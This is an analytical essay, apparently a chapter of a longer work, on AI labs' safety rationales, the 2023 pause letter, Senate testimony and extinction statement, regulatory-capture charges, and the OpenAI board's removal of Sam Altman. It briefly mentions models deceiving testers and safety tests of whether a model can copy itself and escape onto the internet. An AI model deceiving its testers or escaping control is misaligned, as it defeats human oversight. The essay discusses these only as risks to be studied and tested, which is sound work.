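Anthropic has a commercial side because of the theory behind the company. Some dangers appear only in very capable models. For example, researchers can't study deception in a model too weak to deceive its testers. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models, which are so expensive that a company has to sell products to pay for them. A company with a leading model also has more influence than a university lab, because governments consult it and competitors watch what it does. On this theory, a safety-minded company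 should be at the frontier.

Most of this was already in OpenAI's Charter. What the founders of Anthropic rejected was the people applying it.

The first step is true of only some research, as the simple agent that ran past its coin showed. The theory is strongest for work on deception and other abilities that small models don't have.

Amodei also told Fortune that Anthropic's safety research and its business had "synergies", because companies "value trust and reliability". Inside Anthropic, according to the Journal, the marketing strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to rivals that Amodei has compared to tobacco firms. This makes the concern about existential risk commercially useful, as the strategic reading predicts, although the founders had it before they had any customers.

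### Another racer, or a race to the top?

The obvious objection to founding Anthropic is that people who feared a race added a competitor to it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says that the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei could also have gone to DeepMind in 2019, where he would have had frontier models to study without creating a new lab.

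The founders had also seen OpenAI build commercial products from safety research. Hao points out that scaling laws, code generation and the method of training models on human feedback all began there as safety projects, and that together they produced the company's most successful products. Many safety researchers felt that Altman had taken their work and turned it against its purpose. But any company that sells models to pay for its research is likely to use its own safety work in the same way, even if its managers are honest.

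Anthropic replies that it starts a "race to the top", in which a careful company's success puts pressure on the others to be as careful. In the race argument, a new lab lowers the risk only if *p*(*g* − *n*), its chance of winning times its advantage in safety, is greater than *h*, the risk from extra hurry. If copying the new lab leads rivals to reduce their own risk by *s*, the limit on *h* rises to *p*(*g* − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

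Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI would carry a 20% risk if a rival built it and a 10% risk if a small newcomer did, and that the newcomer has a 10% chance of building it first. If the newcomer has no influence on rivals, it does good only if it adds less than one percentage point of risk by speeding up the race. If rivals copy it enough to cut their own risk by five points, that limit rises to 5.5 points, 4.5 of which come from the copying. On these numbers, most of the case for starting a lab of 50 people depended on whether bigger companies would imitate it.

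Rival developers have imitated Anthropic's approach to safety to some extent. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how capable its models were. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But copying a framework is easier than delaying a release, and Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report. It is also hard to know what the other companies would have written without Anthropic's example.

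The influence failed in the case of OpenAI's Charter. Its promise to assist a safer project should have mattered more once a serious rival claimed to be that project, but OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, it would be a mistake to help one careful company build AGI first.

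Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has also attacked the phrase "race to the top", and critics have accused Amodei of thinking that only he can be trusted with AI. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that he had never claimed "only Anthropic" could build it safely, and that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. Such rules would raise *s* without relying on developers to follow another company's example.

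Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the company looks great if alignment problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are well beyond those methods. He says a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Daniela Amodei told The Atlantic that Anthropic's own leaders ask themselves whether they might accidentally make things worse, and whether they understand safety as well as they think they do.

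## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of regulatory capture

Most of the quarrels inside OpenAI and DeepMind happened in private. ChatGPT gave existential risk a much larger audience, and over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023 the public heard three warnings: a letter asking for a pause, testimony to the US Senate, and a one-sentence statement about extinction. Critics soon asked what the companies stood to gain from these warnings.

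### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the San Juan meeting, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs wouldn't. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and questioned whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It cited OpenAI's statement that independent review might be important "at some point" before training future systems, and said that point was "now".

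The institute counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

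The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its own staff had written the letter, with advice from Bengio, Russell and others, and that somebody had maliciously added false names before publication. It also guessed that the heads of the labs would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. If so, the letter addressed that pressure by asking for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", so Altman could have signed without committing to stop alone.

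### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him proposing three things:

1. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
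3. Independent auditors would check the results.

Asked where regulation should begin, Altman said the amount of computing power would be the easiest measure, but a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help create new biological agents, would be a better one. He said, "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," and he wanted to spare start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects.

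Altman was much vaguer about why anyone needed a licence. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear, and that he "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which was the closest he came to naming it.

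When a senator quoted one of the most alarming sentences Altman had written, Altman did not pursue the point. This counts against the claim that he was using extinction to frighten Congress.

Other parts of the hearing better support his critics. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the best models, Altman saw "benefits and danger". One benefit, he said, was that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus supported an agency but warned that regulatory capture could produce rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's request as a "smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation anyway may as well help to write it.

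Altman's personal motive was less obvious than most chief executives' would have been. He told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance, but he could still have wanted the company to beat its rivals.

### The one-sentence statement

The third warning came out on 30 May, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a research non-profit, kept the statement to one sentence so that experts who disagreed about much else could sign it and see how many others were worried. It also avoided a repeat of the false names by checking each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

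Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed this time, along with Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. So did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika of Google. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta". Mustafa Suleyman, head of the new company Inflection AI, signed in the same year that he dismissed existential risk as a distraction, so a signature was weak evidence that the signer was worried about it.

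| Company leader | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Mostaque, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Musk, xAI | Yes | No |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No | No |

AI company leaders tended to sign statements that would do little to restrict their own work. A pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI first and its closest competitors soon afterwards. Musk and Mostaque had no language model that strong, so they had little to lose by asking for a pause. The leaders of the three most advanced labs instead signed the extinction statement, which didn't ask anyone to do anything. None of this shows that they were lying about the danger, but a signature is better evidence of belief when the signatory has something to lose by signing.

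### Baptists and bootleggers

A week later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the regulatory capture charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed an idea from economists who study reform movements. In their account, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s had support from both Baptists, who believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers, who wanted legal sales to stop because they sold alcohol illegally.

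Andreessen wrote that the Baptists of AI truly think it might kill everyone: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if government licences protected them from start-ups and open-source projects. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He gave the example of the 2010 banking reform, saying that reformers wanted to shrink banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks shaped the law and ended up much larger.

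Andreessen also offered an explanation for why people who fear AI build it anyway. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." By this reasoning, AI developers who warn of extinction are indirectly boasting about their work.

His theory doesn't depend on anybody lying about the danger. The fear could be sincere, and even correct, and the result could still be a cartel. That makes it stronger than the usual accusation of hypocrisy, but it also means that the theory says nothing about whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen dealt with that separately. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, pointed out that the same essay promises every child an AI tutor of infinite patience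 and compassion. (A toaster has neither.)

Andreessen also had a stake, because his firm invests in the start-ups that a cartel would shut out. According to Fortune (2023), he repeated the argument that July on a podcast his firm sponsored.

### Why open-source developers were afraid

A licensing rule could protect large companies in two ways, and the simpler one is cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million in tests, staff and lawyers. That is 1% of annual sales for a company with sales of $2 billion, and 50% for one with sales of $40 million. Altman's threshold would exempt the small company until it trained a frontier model, which is also when it would start to compete with OpenAI.

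But the small company would need a lot of money to get that far. If the training run cost $200 million, the licence would add a tenth to the bill, a burden but probably not enough to decide who enters the market. Delay could matter more, especially if officials took months over an application while the incumbents kept selling.

Marcus told the senators that the agency should have the authority "to call things back". OpenAI could comply by switching a model off on its own servers, but a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Above the threshold, such a rule might therefore amount to a ban on releasing models openly. Altman's promise to spare open-source projects covered only weaker models, so it was little comfort to Meta, which had the money to train frontier models and wanted to give them away.

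### Ng and LeCun accuse the companies

In late October 2023, just before the British government's international summit on AI safety, Andrew Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear as a weapon. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling AI licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though he also said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

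Ng named no companies, but Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name. In posts quoted by DailyAI, he wrote that they were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He thought that if they succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everybody reads and sees. He had also argued for years that the fear of extinction was technically mistaken.

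Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng on X that one fact didn't fit the conspiracy theory: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" the people who wanted to ban open research, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He was placing them among the people Andreessen called Baptists, who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous.

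Hinton's reply counters the view that only companies spread the fear. It doesn't refute Ng, who had accused companies rather than retired professors, and lobbyists can make good use of a warning even when the person who gave it was sincere.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind wasn't seeking regulatory capture. In the interview, carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, deliberate misuse, and the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control. He wanted work on the third to start early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

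That is a reasonable case for regulation, but Google might still gain from regulation. DeepMind was advising the British government on AI before the summit, so LeCun was right that the company had influence. He was less convincing about the company's motives, since DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to limit their owner's control of AGI. LeCun also worked for Meta, which a ban on powerful open models would probably have hurt most.

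LeCun repeated the charge after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack in 2025 and a senator called for tougher rules. He accused the company of using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. US officials have since made similar accusations against Anthropic.

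### The objection from AI ethics researchers

Researchers who study the present harms of AI complained that talk of extinction was taking attention away from people AI was already hurting, and making the products sound more impressive than they were. Unlike some other critics, they weren't defending the industry's freedom to release models.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and an adviser to the AI Now Institute, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that was "unmoored from scientific evidence". She wrote that large companies were using it to promote their products and protect their position. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, telling ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

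The pause letter had drawn criticism from some of the people it cited. The first source in its notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, called the letter sensationalist and said it dwelt on science fiction at the expense of current problems.

The organisers of both documents denied that anyone had to choose between addressing existential risk and addressing AI's other harms. The Future of Life Institute said that bias, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deserved work too, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. That support weakens the argument, at least against the institute, that the letter's timing suggested an attempt to distract Europe from the Act. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that governments should address malicious use and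 misinformation as well as the risk to human existence.

Whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects is partly a question of fact, and the Senate hearing offers a small test. The head of the best-known AI company was testifying under oath, and his most frightening sentence was already in the record. The senators asked him mostly about elections, jobs, privacy, local news and children. Senator John Kennedy was an exception, asking the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Extinction doesn't seem to have taken up much of the senators' time that morning, though politicians may have behaved differently elsewhere.

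The charge that these warnings are advertising is harder to test, because the same statement can be both a warning and a boast. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Customers may well have taken such talk as a promise of powerful products. But if it helped sell them, more technology companies should have wanted to join in.

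### What the largest companies said

The heads of the largest technology companies mostly did not warn of extinction from AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Amazon's current chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised AI at length in his 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and avoided the question.

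Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably earned more from the AI boom than any other, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, once said that humanity might lose control of the technology. By the Paris summit in February 2025, he thought that "the biggest risk could be missing out", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's collection of leading AI companies' statements on extreme risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a "moral panic". At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of one of the biggest technology companies who had plainly called AI an existential risk.

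This is strong evidence against the charge as applied to "Big Tech", which is roughly the version Ng made. If frightening people about extinction were good for large technology companies, we would expect Nvidia and Amazon to promote that fear, but they have done little of this.

A critic can limit the charge of regulatory capture to specialist AI labs, which makes some sense. Talk of extinction could put off Apple's phone customers, while OpenAI has to persuade investors that AI will change everything. Microsoft could also leave the warnings to OpenAI and still share the profits. But limiting the charge this way makes it harder to explain why Microsoft's own chief technology officer signed the extinction statement.

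### Do researchers without a stake agree?

In the AI Impacts survey that Field cites, the largest relevant one, roughly 40% of conference authors put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

Company executives didn't invent a worry that common. Bengio and Russell, who signed both documents, held university posts, and Legg had written about extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. The survey is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, since knowing how to train neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction. Some respondents also had a stake in the answer, because many AI researchers work for companies or hope to, and researchers can enjoy being told that their work is important. People who fear the future of AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire on the subject. Even so, those biases would have to be very large for a fringe opinion to reach 40% in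 the survey.

### Did the companies want to be regulated?

Regulatory capture requires companies to seek rules, which fits poorly with OpenAI's conduct after the hearing. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. When Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, this time he said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, citing The Washington Post.

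These episodes are closer to evidence against regulatory capture than evidence for it, though critics often cite them as proof. If licensing would have protected OpenAI from competitors in 2023, it should have looked even better in 2025, when OpenAI was richer and had more competitors. The episodes support a simpler explanation, that Altman asked for regulation while Congress seemed keen on it and stopped when the mood changed. He risked little by asking in 2023, because no bill existed that he would have had to obey.

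Altman has a partial defence on Europe. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the more powerful systems on the way to AGI, not for what current models could do. Someone who holds that view could consistently ask Washington for strict rules on future models and Brussels for lighter ones on current products. That view also suits a company that sells current products, and the defence doesn't cover 2025, when the models were much closer to the ones he had said would need a licence.

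By July 2026, when Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body, Congress had still not created the licensing agency Altman proposed, so Andreessen's prediction that those he called "bootleggers" would win had not come true.

### Altman's statements, 2015 to 2025

Altman is the best case for the strategic reading because he has said so much over so long a period.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI at the time |
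|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Not yet founded |
| Early 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | ChatGPT was a few months old |
| May 2023 | The US should license powerful models; reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Leading the field with GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Days before the board removed him |
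| September 2024 | AI will change the labour market, the only drawback he specified in an essay on its future | Growing fast and raising money |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" | Facing many more competitors |
| 2025 | Living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable" | Selling to a mass market |

He was most alarmed before he had a company and in the first months after ChatGPT, and he grew calmer as the business grew. If he had been using fear to sell his products, he should have expressed more of it as he had more to sell. A growing company has good reasons to sound reassuring, since fear leads legislators to pass laws and makes customers hesitate. So if his interests have distorted what he says, his later optimism is more suspect than his early alarm.

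Altman may have changed his mind. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without catastrophe, and in his essay that year he argued that society is "resilient" and adapts quickly. ChatGPT's record is some evidence about the safety of chatbots, but little about the safety of a system that can outwit the people who test it, which he had feared in 2015.

His company's official position did not soften as much as his own. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that could improve itself.

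## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Four of OpenAI's directors fired Altman days after he said he didn't think people were going to go extinct. They accused him of a lack of candour and didn't mention extinction. He was back in charge within five days, and people still disagree about how much the directors' fear of AI contributed to his firing.

### A board with no investors to answer to

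OpenAI had run a for-profit business since 2019, but a nonprofit still controlled it. The nonprofit's board chose the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no seat on the board. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

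The directors of a charity have more freedom to fire a chief executive than those of an ordinary company, who would find it hard to justify firing one whose product was world-famous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify in *Musk v. Altman*, told the jury that a non-profit board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

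OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any of the others in writing, without a meeting or warning. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis (who worked for Musk) and the former congressman Will Hurd left, which reduced the number needed to four. The six remaining directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

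Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties.

### Five days in November

Hayden Field (2026) used trial exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, at about noon in California, and published the news half an hour later. Microsoft had almost no notice. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

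On Saturday the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", McCauley testified. Investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors discussed that and a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run both companies.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records Sutskever's questioning under oath in October 2025, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he didn't think these qualified.

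Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati planned to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages that night. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether the news was good or bad, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." She described Shear as "rando twitch guy".

By Monday morning Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and had offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. In an open letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

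The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What the employees stood to lose

The employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Staff who had taken much of their pay in shares might have been left with very little. The sale went ahead after he came back.

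But the share sale can't explain every signature. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he said he hadn't worried that weekend about losing his own shares. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman.

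Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft's offer meant that employees who signed would have a job whichever side gave way, while the 25 who didn't sign risked working for a returning Altman who could see that their names were missing. The shares would have been worth little if everyone had left, so anyone who signed for the money was betting that the directors would give in first. The 97% signing rate is therefore a poor measure of either the staff's admiration for Altman or their greed.

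### Why they fired him

Three possible causes of the dismissal appear in accounts from the directors, their main witness and WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate.

| Account | Distrust of Altman's candour | Safety procedures | Fear of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's announcement, 2023 | The only reason given | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though it cites the mission |
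| WilmerHale's review, 2024 | A breakdown of trust | Not a concern about product safety | Not a concern about the pace of development |
| Toner, 2024 and 2026 | Central | Altman misinformed the board about them | Not given as a separate reason |
| McCauley, 2026 | Central | Doubts that the board had real oversight | The stakes were "going to get a lot higher" |
| Sutskever, 2025 and 2026 | Central | One episode in his memo | Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" |
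| Murati, 2026 | He was "not always" honest | One episode, but safety wasn't her complaint | Not given as a reason |

#### Candour

Toner told the court that a pattern of behaviour, rather than "one single cause", led to the removal. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board. Toner first heard about it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had complained. She has four children with Musk, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's. Toner also said in 2024 that Altman hid from the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

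The fullest list of complaints is in a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of weakening his executives and turning them against each other. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

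Much of the memo was second-hand. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. She also passed on a claim, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to other people named in the memo either, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

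Sutskever and Murati are therefore closer to one witness than two. But Murati has confirmed the main complaint under oath, agreeing that Altman undermined her and set executives against each other. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her saying that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had given Altman written complaints about his management in September 2022, when she had no prospect of replacing him. The evidence that Altman was not candid looks fairly strong, even if some of the stories in the memo turn out to be wrong.

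The directors also had their own grievances. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October, and the memo describes an episode in which Altman made conflicting promises to Sutskever and a colleague about how the company would be run. A paper Toner co-wrote that autumn discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety record and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

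#### Safety procedures

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that its procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without its approval, according to Local News Matters (2026). In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated model. Toner said the safety board hadn't reviewed it, and that Altman told the directors no review was needed.

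Murati gave the most damaging evidence on this point. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. A section of Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

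The directors were bothered that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, and the directors don't seem to have thought it was. The dispute over procedures is therefore mostly an example of the first cause. This also explains how WilmerHale could rule out a concern about product safety while Toner kept talking about safety reviews, since her complaint was about the information she got.

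#### Fear of AGI

The chronology of Altman's removal counts against the theory, popular at the time, that the directors had seen something frightening. On the day he returned, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a project called Q*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. But Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year, and said he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Three board resignations made the dismissal possible in 2023, which explains the timing without a breakthrough.

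AGI played a more indirect part. A board that expects its company to build AGI will one day have to decide whether a system is safe to release, relying mostly on what the chief executive says. If he misleads the directors about a chatbot, they have reason to expect worse when more depends on his word. McCauley made this kind of argument in her remark about rising stakes, as did Sutskever with the phrase "not conducive to safe AGI", which Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes from his trial testimony. Dario Amodei had distrusted Altman for much the same reason three years earlier.

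The board's distrust of Altman was probably necessary for his dismissal, while the fear of AGI made it seem more urgent. Boards of ordinary companies sometimes fire chief executives they believe are lying to them, and OpenAI's board might still have done so without the fear of AGI. There is no sign that these directors would have fired Altman simply for building AGI if they had trusted him, and the board had approved a further $10 billion from Microsoft earlier that year.

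The fear does more to explain how the directors behaved over the weekend. Most boards would have given in quickly once executives told them the company was about to collapse. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This is the most direct evidence that AGI was on their minds, and they said it in private. But the source is a hurried text from someone who was by then helping Altman. The directors also gave in within two days.

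### Murati and the missing explanation

Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, then put her name first on the letter calling for his return. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She also testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". On Monday she asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to show support publicly so that OpenAI wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis or Elon".

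Toner disagreed. She said Murati had wanted the directors to legitimise their decision, when Murati herself could best have done that by telling her staff what she had told the board. Toner said Murati wanted to know how the wind was blowing before she took a side, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women have a point, because Murati had never asked for a dismissal, as far as the evidence shows, but the directors couldn't easily explain themselves without exposing her.

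OpenAI's 770 employees learned that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but heard no examples. The board's Sunday statement again referred only to his "behavior and lack of transparency". Many of the examples came out in court two and a half years later.

### How people read it afterwards

#### A failed takeover by believers in doom

Within days, investors and commentators were blaming effective altruism for Altman's removal. The movement was already in disgrace, because a jury had convicted its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud two weeks earlier. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Altman's return was celebrated by supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement named in mockery of effective altruism that wants AI built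 as fast as possible. In 2026 Yann LeCun was still blaming effective altruists for the fear inside AI companies.

OpenAI's lawyers pursued a version of this reading when they questioned Sutskever. He confirmed, somewhat vaguely, that Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Asked about the proposed merger, Sutskever recalled a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He said he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once, and Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had started them.

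The merger talks are the best evidence for this reading, since OpenAI's directors were ready to hand the company to a more safety-minded rival. But a merger would also have been an extreme way to keep the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a safer project. The directors also considered it at a time when OpenAI seemed about to collapse.

The directors were already legally in charge of OpenAI, so "takeover" is an odd word for Altman's removal. People who call it that also have to leave out Sutskever and D'Angelo, whose votes were needed for a majority, and the executives who brought the complaints. They have to ignore the directors' first choice of replacement, Murati, who already ran OpenAI's products. Shear, who replaced her, fits the takeover theory better because he had said publicly that AI development should slow down a great deal. But when he took the job, he wrote that the board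 hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he wouldn't have accepted without its support for selling OpenAI's models.

#### A failure of governance

Sutskever himself said that the process was "rushed" and that the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. The directors relied on a memo whose claims its author hadn't checked. They had not agreed on a successor or prepared an answer for the staff or Microsoft. According to California Insider, Altman said that the board could legally fire him but that in practice it "didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

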